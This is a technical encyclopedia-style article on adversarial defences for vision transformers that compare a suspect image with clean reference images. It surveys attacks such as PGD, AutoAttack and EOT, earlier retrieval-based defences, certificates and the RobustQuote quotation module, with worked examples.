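# Adversarial defences that compare inputs with clean reference images in vision transformers

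## Vision transformers, adversarial images and clean references

Adversarial defences with clean reference images are methods for keeping an image classifier accurate when someone has tampered with the picture. An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An attacker can make a good classifier give a wrong answer by applying computed pixel changes that are too small for a person to notice. These defences give the network the suspect picture along with reference images that the defender has chosen and trusts. The network computes internal features for all the pictures, and the defence uses the features of the references to replace or correct those of the suspect image. Vision transformers suit this scheme because they keep a separate feature vector for each small square of an image, and a program can compare these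 vectors across images one by one.

### From patches to a prediction

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, a type of network already standard for text, to images with as few changes as they could. A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, so the model first cuts an image of H × W pixels into squares of P × P pixels, which makes N = HW/P² patches. A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches yields 196. A learned linear map turns the raw colour values of each patch into a vector of D numbers, called the patch token. In ViT-Base, the smallest model in the paper, D is 768. The model adds a learned position embedding to each token because the sequence would not otherwise show where in the image each patch came from.

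The class token, written [cls], is an extra vector at the front of the sequence. It belongs to no patch and starts with the same learned values for every image. As the sequence passes through the layers (12 in ViT-Base), the class token takes in information from the patch tokens. A small classification head then computes the class from the class token alone, so a change in the pixels can change the predicted class only by changing the class token. *RobustQuote* (2025), which presents a defence of the same name, therefore treats the class token as potentially the main carrier of an attack.

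The tokens exchange information through attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives the standard formula. With D for the length of the vectors, it reads:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√D) V

Three learned linear maps produce a query, a key and a value from each token, and the matrices Q, K and V hold these vectors as rows. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which scores how well they match. Dividing by √D keeps the scores in a moderate range when the vectors have many entries. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The output for each token is the average of the values, weighted by that token's row.

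In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from one image. In cross-attention, the queries come from one image and the keys or values from another. This is one way to use a reference image's features when processing an input.

Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel and then passes every token separately through a small two-layer network. After each step, a residual connection adds the result to the token's previous value. Attention spans the whole image, so a change in one corner can affect every token from the first layer onwards. Because the residual connection adds to a token rather than overwriting it, a corrupted component remains unless a later layer cancels it.

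### Adversarial perturbations and how attackers find them

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition of an adversarial example. If a classifier correctly assigns an image x to class c, an altered image z is adversarial when the classifier gives its highest score to another class, z is still a valid image, and the distance between x and z is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The distance is most often the largest change in any single pixel value, written ℓ∞. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 on the common scale from 0 to 255.

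Networks without a defence fail at much smaller budgets. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, report results for CLIP with a vision transformer as its image encoder. CLIP is a network that matches images with text descriptions. At a budget of 1/255, its accuracy fell from 65.5% to 1.1% on flower photographs and from 83.9% to 0.7% on pictures of food. The first figure in each pair is the clean accuracy, and the second is the robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still gets right after a stated attack. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and a better attack may lower it further.

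Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack. The attacker computes how the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, changes with each pixel. The attacker then moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss and clips the result back into the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues write this step as xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL)) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), where Π does the clipping. PGD-20 means twenty such steps. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget for each of five test images, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better.

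PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. When that probability is very close to one, the gradient almost vanishes and PGD has no direction to follow. The C&W loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, derives from the objectives in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It is the highest raw score among the wrong classes minus the raw score of the correct class, so it is positive when a wrong class scores highest. The choice of loss can greatly affect measured robustness. For one defended model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Croce and Hein measured 79.67% robust accuracy with an attack on cross-entropy and 41.16% with one on a loss built from score differences.

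*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not use gradients. It starts from random vertical stripes, then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, shifts its colours as far as the perturbation limit allows, and keeps the change only if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake. The squares shrink as the search continues.

AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, FAB, which searches for the smallest change that flips the model's answer, and Square. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that use no randomness. They found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

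### Training on attacked images

The defence that has held up best against such tests is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues pose it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For a training image x with label y, the inner maximisation finds the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. PGD approximates this in practice. The outer minimisation then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss on the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the model had a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a reported accuracy under attack of 47.04% at a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack later lowered the accuracy under attack to 44.04%, a modest correction compared with others in that study.

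TRADES, the variant that RobustQuote uses, separates accuracy from stability. In Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the loss has one term for each, and for classifiers with many classes the usual form is

cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term rewards correct answers on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for the clean and the attacked image, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.53% to 50.64% and clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%.

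Adversarial training works well on vision transformers when the training recipe suits them. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) dropped the heavy image distortions that transformers normally need in training. They reached up to 47.60% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. A defence with reference images has to beat such a transformer to be worth using. If it also uses adversarial training, as RobustQuote does, the fair comparison is with the same network trained in the same way but without references.

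### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture, its weights and a full description of the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, specify that if the defence uses randomness at test time, the attacker knows its distribution but not the outcome. A white-box attacker may therefore know every image in the reference pool but not which ones the defender will draw at random.

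A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the output. Score-based attacks use the scores for all classes, while decision-based attacks use only the final label. Square is score-based, although *RobustQuote* lists it as decision-based. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network and applies it to the target. Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, found that adversarial images do not readily transfer between transformers and convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier. They also found that an ensemble of the two types resisted black-box attacks but failed against an adaptive white-box attack, which uses full knowledge of the defence to target its weakest part.

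Adaptive attacks are necessary because a defence can make gradients useless or misleading without removing the adversarial examples within the budget. This is called gradient masking. It makes PGD fail, so the measured robust accuracy is high. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference depended on gradient masking, and they broke six of these completely and one partially. They also list warning signs: a black-box attack outperforms a white-box one, a single large step works better than many small ones, or the attack still fails on some images when the budget is unlimited.

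TRADES itself can produce the effect. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained the same network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, changing only the random seed. One run scored 24.41% under PGD-10 and 20.27% under AutoAttack, a normal gap. Another scored 28.72% under PGD-10 but only 10.42% under AutoAttack, and Square alone reduced its score to 12.15%. With β = 1, all ten runs showed the problem at every batch size and learning rate they tried, while with β = 6 at most one in ten did. RobustQuote trains with β = 2 and an initial learning rate of 0.1, which is on the risky side, but its datasets have only ten classes, and Li and colleagues found the problem more likely with more classes. PGD results for such a model at least need checking with other attacks.

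Randomness in the defence also makes PGD less effective, because the network behaves a little differently on each run and the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. The standard solution is expectation over transformation (EOT), which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced to make perturbations that survive changes such as a new viewing angle. The attacker samples many outcomes t of the random process and follows the average of their gradients. For a defence with random references, t is the random choice of references. The average approximates the gradient of the expected output because ∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and, using only the two PGD versions from AutoAttack, reduced the robust accuracy of one randomised CIFAR-10 defence from a published 52.8% to 26.3%.

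### What a clean reference can supply

In all these attacks, the attacker controls the pixels of the input image, while the defender picks the references. If the network processes each reference separately, the attack cannot change the references' features at any layer, but it may have changed the input's features. RobustQuote uses this difference to rebuild the class token and correct the patch tokens of a classifier. A few-shot anomaly detector built on DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer, uses it to compare the patches of an object with those of a few normal examples.

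An attacker can still influence the result when the references are clean, because the queries in cross-attention come from the input and affect the attention weights. For example, a perturbation might move the query of a cat picture towards the key of a dog reference, and the output would then describe a dog. However, if all the values come from references, the attacker cannot insert arbitrary values, because the attention step always returns a weighted average of the reference values.

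The most direct protection a reference image can offer comes from its clean feature values. These values stay clean even if the attacker has seen the image, so a defence that relies on them should keep most of its advantage when the attacker knows the exact references.

References can also carry information about the classes, as when a labelled picture shows the network what a truck looks like. An ordinary classifier has already learned this from thousands of training images, so one more truck should add little. An anomaly detector with only a handful of normal examples depends on them more, because they are its only information about what is normal. Class information should also help on unattacked images, and a fixed set of stored class features could provide it equally well as newly drawn pictures.

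Clean references may also help by being unpredictable. If the defender draws new references after the attacker has submitted the image, a perturbation tuned to one draw has to work against another. The references need not be informative for this purpose, as long as they change the computation enough to make the prepared perturbation less effective, and other sources of randomness might have the same effect. *RobustQuote* bases its argument mainly on this asymmetry between attacker and defender. Any benefit from unpredictability should disappear when the attacker knows the draw, and it should shrink under EOT if one perturbation can work across many draws from the pool.

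## Earlier defences that looked up clean images

Before vision transformers, researchers defended convolutional networks by searching a large collection of clean images at inference for ones that resembled the input. They reasoned that natural photographs occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pixel arrays. This part is called the image manifold, and a classifier learns its task only from images on it. If an adversarial perturbation pushes an image off the manifold, the classifier has not learned how to handle the result. A defender could then undo the attack by replacing the image with a nearby one known to lie on the manifold.

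### Projecting features onto a convex hull

Zhao and Cho (2018), in *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, made this replacement in feature space. A pretrained network φ′ first computes features for the input x, and a search engine returns the K images in the reference pool with the closest features. A second network φ then computes features for x and for its neighbours x′₁ to x′_K, and an attention step combines the neighbours:

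β_k = φ(x′_k)ᵀ U φ(x), α = softmax(β), P(x) = Σ α_k φ(x′_k)

The network uses a learned matrix U to score how well each neighbour matches the input. Because α comes from a softmax, P(x) is a weighted average of the neighbours' features and lies in their convex hull, the set of all such averages. Finding the point of the hull closest to φ(x) would require a computationally intensive optimisation for every image, so the network instead learns weights that lead to correct classifications. The final classifier g receives only P(x), so an attacker can shift the weights but not insert features, as in RobustQuote's attention over references. Here, an attack can also change which neighbours the engine finds.

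Ordinary training covers only a few points of each hull, so g may perform poorly at the others. Zhao and Cho added local mixup to prevent this. It draws the K weights at random and uses them to mix both the features and the labels of the neighbours, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label in the same proportions. With five neighbours, this raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72.57% to 75.60%. With ten neighbours, accuracy reached 80.80%, still below the plain network's 85.15%.

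Zhao and Cho tested two attacks. In the direct attack, the attacker has access to the whole system except the search engine and the reference pool. In the retrieval attack, the attacker has φ′ and a classifier trained with it, and perturbs the image to fool both, which may also lead the search to the wrong neighbours. The table gives accuracy under the retrieval attack, first for the plain network and then for the version with ten neighbours and local mixup. FGSM takes a single gradient step, iFGSM takes several, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the label. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. For ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the top five predictions.

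| Dataset | No attack | FGSM | iFGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.15 / 80.80 | 4.22 / 33.47 | 2.59 / 54.36 | 0.34 / 71.26 |
| SVHN | 95.48 / 92.49 | 21.61 / 43.49 | 11.17 / 65.50 | 4.28 / 84.10 |
| ImageNet | 88.98 / 77.68 | 11.65 / 14.70 | 1.82 / 17.67 | 0.16 / 35.71 |

These results are for the largest perturbation tested in each case, which typically changed each colour value by 1.6 to 7 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. They probably overstate the defence's robustness, because the attacker never maximises the loss of the complete system. DeepFool stops as soon as it has fooled the substitute model, so a larger perturbation budget hardly helps it. On ImageNet, accuracy was 35.74% at the smallest budget and 35.71% at one four times as large. The defence did worst on ImageNet, where Zhao and Cho used the same features for the search and for the attention weights, so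 a perturbation that disturbed one also disturbed the other.

Under the direct attack, the retrieval network beat the plain one on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 this attack did more damage than the retrieval attack. The conference version, *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks against Adversarial Examples* (Zhao and Cho, 2019), adds a comparison of top-1 accuracy on ImageNet under PGD. The plain network scored 3.1% and the retrieval network 25.9%, but retrieval lowered accuracy on clean images from 69.5% to 60.2%. Retrieving a longer list of neighbours and picking ten at random raised accuracy under attack to 28.4%. This is an early form of the random reference draw, although Zhao and Cho report no EOT attack against it. A much simpler defence, which averages predictions over crops of the input and needs no reference images, reached 41.5%.

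Zhao and Cho attribute most of the robustness to the search, because most of the images it retrieved under attack still showed the right class or a similar one. They also see the search step's lack of a gradient as an advantage, but this benefit may be only gradient masking.

### Searching billions of web images

*Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) enlarged the reference pool to about 50 billion public images from a social media site and dropped the special training. The defence finds the input's 50 nearest neighbours in the feature space of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and averages the class probabilities that ResNet-50 gives them. ResNet-50 classifies the whole pool in advance and never classifies the input itself.

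Some neighbours show nothing that belongs to any ImageNet class, and the network spreads its probability over many classes for them. Dubey and colleagues therefore tried three ways of weighting the average. The first treats all neighbours equally. The second gives more weight to neighbours whose probabilities have low entropy, meaning that they are concentrated on few classes. The third worked best and compares the highest probability ŝ₁ with the next twenty:

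w = Σ (ŝ₁ − ŝ_m)³, for m from 2 to 21

A neighbour with 90% of its probability on one class counts nearly 40 times as much as a neighbour with 30%, if the remaining probability is spread evenly over those twenty classes. With a pool of one billion images, weighting neighbours this way raised accuracy under attack to 46.2%, from 41.5% with equal weights.

In the grey-box test, the attacker ran PGD on the defender's own ResNet-50 without knowing about the search. In the black-box test, the attacker used a smaller network, ResNet-18, as a substitute. The perturbation could be up to 6% of the length of the image vector. Accuracies are in percent, with the third weighting rule:

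| Reference pool | Clean | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet training set, 1.3 million | 47.1 | 28.6 | 31.2 |
| Flickr photographs, 100 million | 61.3 | 30.9 | 39.5 |
| Images with matching hashtags, 1 billion | 68.1 | 46.2 | 58.7 |
| Unselected images, 50 billion | 67.6 | 42.7 | 49.1 |

Each doubling of the pool raised accuracy by a roughly constant number of percentage points. A pool chosen by hashtags related to the ImageNet classes did 1 to 4 points better than an unselected pool of the same size. The 50-billion-image pool did worse than the one-billion-image pool, perhaps partly because its features had to be compressed more heavily. The gain over simpler methods was small, and in the same grey-box comparison the crop-averaging defence reached 45.6% without a pool.

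Dubey and colleagues then designed two attacks for an adversary who knows about the defence. One adds a term to the usual loss for the predictions on the neighbours. The other looks up the 50 nearest neighbours of the clean image and changes the pixels to move the image's features away from theirs. The defence gave only limited protection when the attacker had the defender's own database. In another test, the attacker and defender each had 500 million images. The defence still worked when the two databases had little overlap, but accuracy fell quickly as they overlapped more.

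The defence thus depends on keeping the pool secret. Dubey and colleagues concede that secrecy offers no protection in a true white-box setting, but they consider the approach practical because few attackers could obtain the same hundreds of millions of images. Secrecy also does not solve a problem noted in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), that Euclidean distance between features is not a robust measure of how similar two images are.

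### Attacks on the search step

Deep k-nearest neighbours, which Papernot and McDaniel proposed in 2018, is the clearest case of a later attack overturning a result. It compares the input with stored training images at several layers of a network and takes a vote among the labels of the nearest ones. Gradient attacks are hard to apply to it because each stored image either counts as a neighbour or does not, so a small change to the input usually leaves the vote unchanged.

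Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced this all-or-nothing vote with a smooth approximation, in which a stored image's influence fades gradually as its distance passes a threshold η. The attacker can then use gradient descent to move the input towards stored images of a wrong class at all layers at once. They assumed that the attacker knows the stored images, which have the same role in this classifier as weights in an ordinary network.

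On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this attack cut accuracy from 98.83% to 17.44% when each pixel could change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and to zero when the limit was 0.3. Papernot and McDaniel's own adaptive attack, which moves the input's first-layer features towards those of a single image from another class, had reduced accuracy only to 88.91% at a limit of 0.2. The defence also produces a credibility score meant to expose adversarial images, but a threshold that lowered clean accuracy to 91.15% still let through 28% of the successful attacks at 0.2.

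Later attacks took the same approach. *AdvKnn* (2019) trains a small network to approximate the neighbour search and takes gradients from that network. *ASK* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a loss that compares the input's similarity to stored images of its own class with its similarity to the closest images of every other class. This attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network by at least 13% more than the two earlier attacks it was compared with.

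These three attacks targeted deep k-nearest neighbours and plain nearest-neighbour classifiers, so their results do not directly apply to Zhao and Cho's network or the web-scale search. However, they show that an attacker can succeed even though a neighbour search has no gradient. The published figures for both defences are therefore evidence of robustness against attackers who cannot see the reference pool, and they probably overstate robustness against attackers who can.

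### Better features instead of more images

Taking features from an earlier layer can make the search more robust to attacks. Dubey and colleagues found that accuracy then fell more slowly as the perturbation grew, but started lower, because early features also respond to differences unrelated to the class. Zhao and Cho had considered the extreme case of searching on raw pixels, which an imperceptible attack would barely affect but which would probably be less accurate on clean images.

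Adversarial training offers a better compromise. In *THAT*, Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) trained a network with two outputs, one for the class and one for a feature vector of 128 numbers. They trained the class output to label attacked images correctly, and the feature output to place each attacked image close to where a separate, frozen network places the clean original, and far from other images. To classify by look-up, the defender stores the frozen network's features for all 1.28 million ImageNet training images and finds the 50 closest to the trained network's features for the input. Each neighbour's label counts with a weight equal to its similarity to the input.

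For comparison, Wu and colleagues used a ResNet-152 with a similar feature output but no adversarial training. Under PGD-10, its softmax classifier scored 0.66%, and a nearest-neighbour vote on its features scored 15.08%. The same vote on the adversarially trained features scored 35.38%. After 500 attack steps, the vote scored 10.71% without adversarial training and 27.67% with it.

The rise from 0.66% to 15.08% may be weak evidence about look-up itself. Wu and colleagues describe no attack aimed at the neighbour search, and in training their PGD attack uses the class output's loss. If the test attack did the same, the 15.08% partly reflects how poorly perturbations made for the class output transfer to the look-up. The robust network's own class output scored 54.69% under PGD-10, compared with 35.38% for the look-up, so a defender who already had this network would have done better without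 the stored images.

The experiment does show how much the features matter to a search. Under the attack setting of Dubey and colleagues, a robust ResNet-152 with 1.28 million stored images scored 45.6%, close to the 46.2% that the earlier defence reached with a billion. Part of this result comes from the larger network. With ResNet-50 on both sides and the ImageNet training set as the pool, the robust features scored 35.3%. Wu and colleagues quote 23.5% for the earlier defence in this setting, but Dubey and colleagues' table gives 28.6%, which reduces the robust features' advantage from 11.8 points to 6.7.

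Other work also suggests that adversarial training makes lookups more robust. *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021) found poor robustness when the stored features came from a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. Adversarial training and a new voting rule together improved robustness to PGD by 50.42% but reduced clean accuracy by 13.34%. Wang and colleagues trained a network directly against their own attack and gained at least 6.9% over standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested searches for photographs of the same landmark. Adversarially trained CLIP features nearly matched the best alternatives on clean queries and lost little under attack, while the alternatives degraded significantly.

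### A certificate for the nearest neighbour

*RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) gave the first robustness certificate for retrieval of the single nearest image. A certificate is a proof, rather than a measurement of robust accuracy, that no perturbation below a stated size can change the outcome, even if the attacker knows the model and every reference image.

The proof uses a margin d, equal to the distance from the input's features to the nearest reference of a wrong class minus the distance to the nearest reference of the right class. If an attack moves the input's features by less than d/2, the distance to that right-class reference grows by less than d/2 and the distance to every wrong-class reference shrinks by less than d/2, so the nearest reference still has the right class.

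It remains to limit how far an attack can move the features. An ordinary network gives no useful limit, so RetrievalGuard adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times and averages the resulting features. Two slightly different images produce largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so their averages cannot be far apart. For feature vectors of length one, the nearest image keeps the right class under any perturbation with an ℓ2 length (the square root of the summed squared changes) below

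r = 2σ Φ⁻¹(1/2 + d/8)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1 and a margin of 0.4, the radius r is about 0.25. An attacker who spread such a change evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image could alter each value by less than a fifth of one level out of 255.

The certified radius r is small even in the best case. Two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart, so r cannot exceed about 1.35σ, and the largest σ in the experiments was 1. By comparison, a perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on an image of this size has an ℓ2 length of about 12. More noise increases the radius the method can certify but makes retrieval less accurate. The results were better when the network had trained on noisy images.

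The certificate covers only ℓ2 perturbations and a single neighbour, and it requires clean references. It holds with 99% probability because the defender must estimate the average from samples. The experiments used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took about three minutes on one graphics processor. The method still rejected roughly 4% of images for which the estimated features gave the right class.

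In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) applied the same averaging to general image encoders, including CLIP, and extended the guarantee to classification and to matching images with text. Their bound limits how far an attack can lower the cosine similarity between the features of the attacked image and those of the clean image, and it depends on how stable the original encoder is under random noise. For an attack with an ℓ2 length of half of σ, the bound guarantees a similarity of 0.57 if noise alone leaves an average of 0.8, but only 0.02 if noise leaves 0.4. With or without a proof, looking up clean images helps only as far as the look-up features are robust.

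## Replacing the class token with reference class tokens

*RobustQuote*, published in May 2025 by Hugo Lemarchant, Hong Liu and Yuta Nakashima of the University of Osaka, moves the look-up of reference images inside a vision transformer. The earlier defences searched a large pool for images that resemble the input. RobustQuote instead draws one reference image per class at random, and a learned attention step weights each one. Adversarial training covers the whole network, including the features that this attention step compares.

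### One reference for each class

The defence is an extra block that fits between two consecutive blocks of an existing transformer. It contains a quotation module, which replaces the input's class token, and a rectification module, which adds a learned correction to the patch tokens. Lemarchant and colleagues compare the network to a student who answers an exam question by quoting from reference documents. A malicious examiner can word a question to mislead the student in one context, but will find it harder to write one that misleads the student with every set of documents.

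The reference pool is part of the training set, sorted by label. For CIFAR-10, it holds about 5,000 images in each of the ten classes. Every training step and every inference uses one newly drawn image per class, which keeps the network from adapting to a particular set. In the published peer review of *RobustQuote*, the authors confirmed that all inputs in a batch share the same reference images to save computation. With a batch size of one, each input gets its own draw.

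The references pass separately through the same transformer blocks as the input. The labels are used only to sort the pool and never enter the network, so the network has to recognise a dog reference as a dog from its features.

The references drawn always include an image of the right class. In Zhao and Cho's retrieval network, an attack could lead the search engine to neighbours that were all of the wrong class. Here the attacker can only change how the attention step weights the references.

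### The quotation step

Let x be the input's class token when it reaches the module, and r₁ to r_C the class tokens of the references for the C classes. The module computes

q = Q(x), k_c = K(r_c), v_c = V(r_c)

s_c = q·k_c / √D, a = softmax(s₁, …, s_C)

x̃ = P(a₁v₁ + … + a_C v_C)

where Q, K, V and P are learned linear maps. The query comes from the input, and the references supply all the keys and values. The mixture x̃ then goes through a small two-layer network of the same size as in an ordinary block, with a residual connection:

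new class token = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The residual connection carries only x̃, rather than the old class token x that an ordinary block would carry, so a corrupted component of x cannot pass straight through.

The old class token affects the new one only through the weights a₁ to a_C. With ten classes, only nine of these weights are free because they sum to one, whereas x has D numbers. As in Zhao and Cho's network, the output stays within a convex hull. Here the hull is formed by the ten vectors P(v_c), but it includes points close to every wrong class.

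The input can still affect the prediction through its patch tokens, which continue into the next transformer block beside the new class token. The class token gathers information from them again in every later block, so with the module after block 7 of 12, the attack can affect it in five more blocks. The rectification module is meant to clean the patch tokens, but it uses the same weights a for the references, so a wrong match can misdirect that correction too.

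No term in the training loss specifies which reference the module should weight most. Lemarchant and colleagues expect it to learn to match cat inputs with cat references because a mixture of unrelated tokens would be of little use for classification. Their tables give accuracies, not attention weights, so they do not show directly how often the right reference receives the most weight.

### A wrong match made of clean vectors

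Suppose the references are a cat, a dog and a truck, and the input shows a cat. Without an attack, the scores are 4, 1 and 0. The attacker changes the input's pixels to move the query away from the cat's key and towards the dog's.

| Scores (cat, dog, truck) | Attention weights |
|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 |
| 3, 2, 0 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 |
| 2, 3, 0 | 0.26, 0.71, 0.04 |

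In the last row, 71% of the weight is on the dog. All three value vectors are still clean, but the new class token mostly represents the wrong animal. It may also be harder to detect than an ordinary corrupted token, because it is close to the token that a real photograph of a dog would produce.

### How far the query can move

The cat's lead over the dog is the difference between their scores. In general, the lead of the right class c over a rival j is

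s_c − s_j = q·(k_c − k_j) / √D

If the attack changes the query by Δq, the keys stay the same and the lead changes by Δq·(k_c − k_j)/√D. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The right reference therefore keeps the highest weight if, for every rival j,

s_c − s_j > ‖Δq‖ ‖k_c − k_j‖ / √D

In the example, the cat led the dog by 3 and the attack shifted the difference by 4, so the order reversed. Suppose D is 256, so that √D is 16, and the two keys are 12 apart. The right-hand side is then 0.75‖Δq‖, so with a lead of 3, the cat stays ahead as long as the query moves by less than 4. This limit is exact for an attacker who can move the query freely, because moving it by 4 in the direction from the cat's key to the dog's produces a tie.

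A large lead is not enough to make the match robust. If training doubled the length of every key, the cat's lead would rise from 3 to 6 and the attention weights would become sharper. But the same movement of the query would also change the lead twice as much, so the safe distance would still be 4. Robustness depends on how far the query lies on the right side of the boundary between two keys, and the attention weights alone are not enough to calculate that distance.

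The mixture may not be useful even when the right reference has the highest weight. With ten classes, if the right reference's score exceeds each of the other nine by g, its weight is 1/(1 + 9e⁻ᵍ). That weight is 23% when g is 1, 69% when g is 3, and 90% when g is about 4.4.

The keys change with every draw, so the condition has to hold for the references used. Ten classes of 5,000 images allow about 10³⁷ different draws, and Lemarchant and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot guess the right one. However, the attacker may not need to guess it if the keys of all dog references lie close together, because a query that moves towards one of them then moves towards most of the others. Training probably encourages such clusters, because any dog in the pool must be able to serve as the dog reference. Clustering makes the references easier to match, but their unpredictability then offers less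 protection.

### The same condition in Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network is a memory that stores a set of vectors and, given a noisy version of one, returns the original. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, proposed a modern version whose update rule is the attention formula:

f(ξ) = X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

Here ξ is the query, the columns of X are the N stored vectors x₁ to x_N, and β equals 1/√D in a transformer. The separation of a stored vector measures how much better it matches itself than it matches any other:

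Δ_i = x_i·x_i − max over j ≠ i of x_i·x_j

If M is the length of the longest stored vector, the retrieval error has the bound

‖f(ξ) − x_i‖ ≤ 2M(N − 1) exp(−β(Δ_i − 2M·max(‖ξ − x_i‖, ‖x_i* − x_i‖)))

where x_i* is the point near x_i at which repeated updates settle. The error bound shrinks exponentially as the separation grows.

The argument for the score lead gives nearly the same result. When the query equals x_i, the unscaled score of x_i exceeds that of every wrong vector by at least Δ_i. Two stored vectors are at most 2M apart, so moving the query by a distance d reduces this lead by at most 2Md. The weight of each wrong vector is then at most exp(−β(Δ_i − 2Md)). Each of the N − 1 wrong vectors can move the output away from x_i by at most 2M times its weight. Adding these up gives the bound of Ramsauer and colleagues without the term for x_i*.

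The bound is useful only when the vectors are long and well separated and the query is close to one of them. With D = 256 and ten mutually orthogonal vectors of length 20, a query at distance 5 from x_i gives an error of at most about 0.0013. At distance 10, the bound is 360, which is useless because no two of these vectors can be more than 40 apart. If the vectors have length 5, the bound is at least 19 even for a query equal to x_i, which again exceeds any possible error.

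RobustQuote differs from this setting because its query comes from a photograph of a different cat and goes through a different learned map, rather than being a noisy copy of a key. The query may therefore lie far from every key and still score highest with the right one. In that case, the condition on the score lead still applies, but the Hopfield bound may not give a useful limit. The module also returns a mixture of values instead of keys, and the distance from this mixture to the right value is at most (1 − a_c) times the largest distance from that value to any other.

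*Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) gives a stronger guarantee for sparse attention, which replaces the softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero. With sparsemax, one such function, attention returns exactly one stored vector if that vector's scaled score is at least 1 higher than every other. In the example, scores of 4, 1, 0 and scores of 3, 2, 0 would both return the pure cat vector, so a weak attack would not change the mixture. Scores of 2, 3, 0 would return the pure dog vector. RobustQuote uses the softmax, so even a small shift in the scores changes its output slightly.

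Retrieving stored features can help when a disturbance is random. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) describes a classifier that stores features of real training images, with equal space for each class, and moves the input's features part of the way towards a retrieved mixture. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, covered squares or altered contrast, average accuracy was 71.65% without retrieval, 73.79% with one retrieval step and 74.35% with two. None of these disturbances was designed to disrupt the retrieval, so the gain does not show that the method resists adversarial attacks.

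### Why a score lead does not certify the network

The conditions so far limit how far the query may move, but the attacker's budget is measured in pixel changes. Converting between the two requires a Lipschitz constant L, which guarantees that the query never moves by more than L times the change in the image. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for a whole classifier, dividing the winning class's lead by L, and by a further √2 for ℓ2 perturbations, gives a radius within which no perturbation can change the answer. For quotation, the radius is the query's safe distance divided by L. The paper stresses that a large lead without a known, small constant is no evidence of robustness, because a very small change to the input can erase that lead in a standard network.

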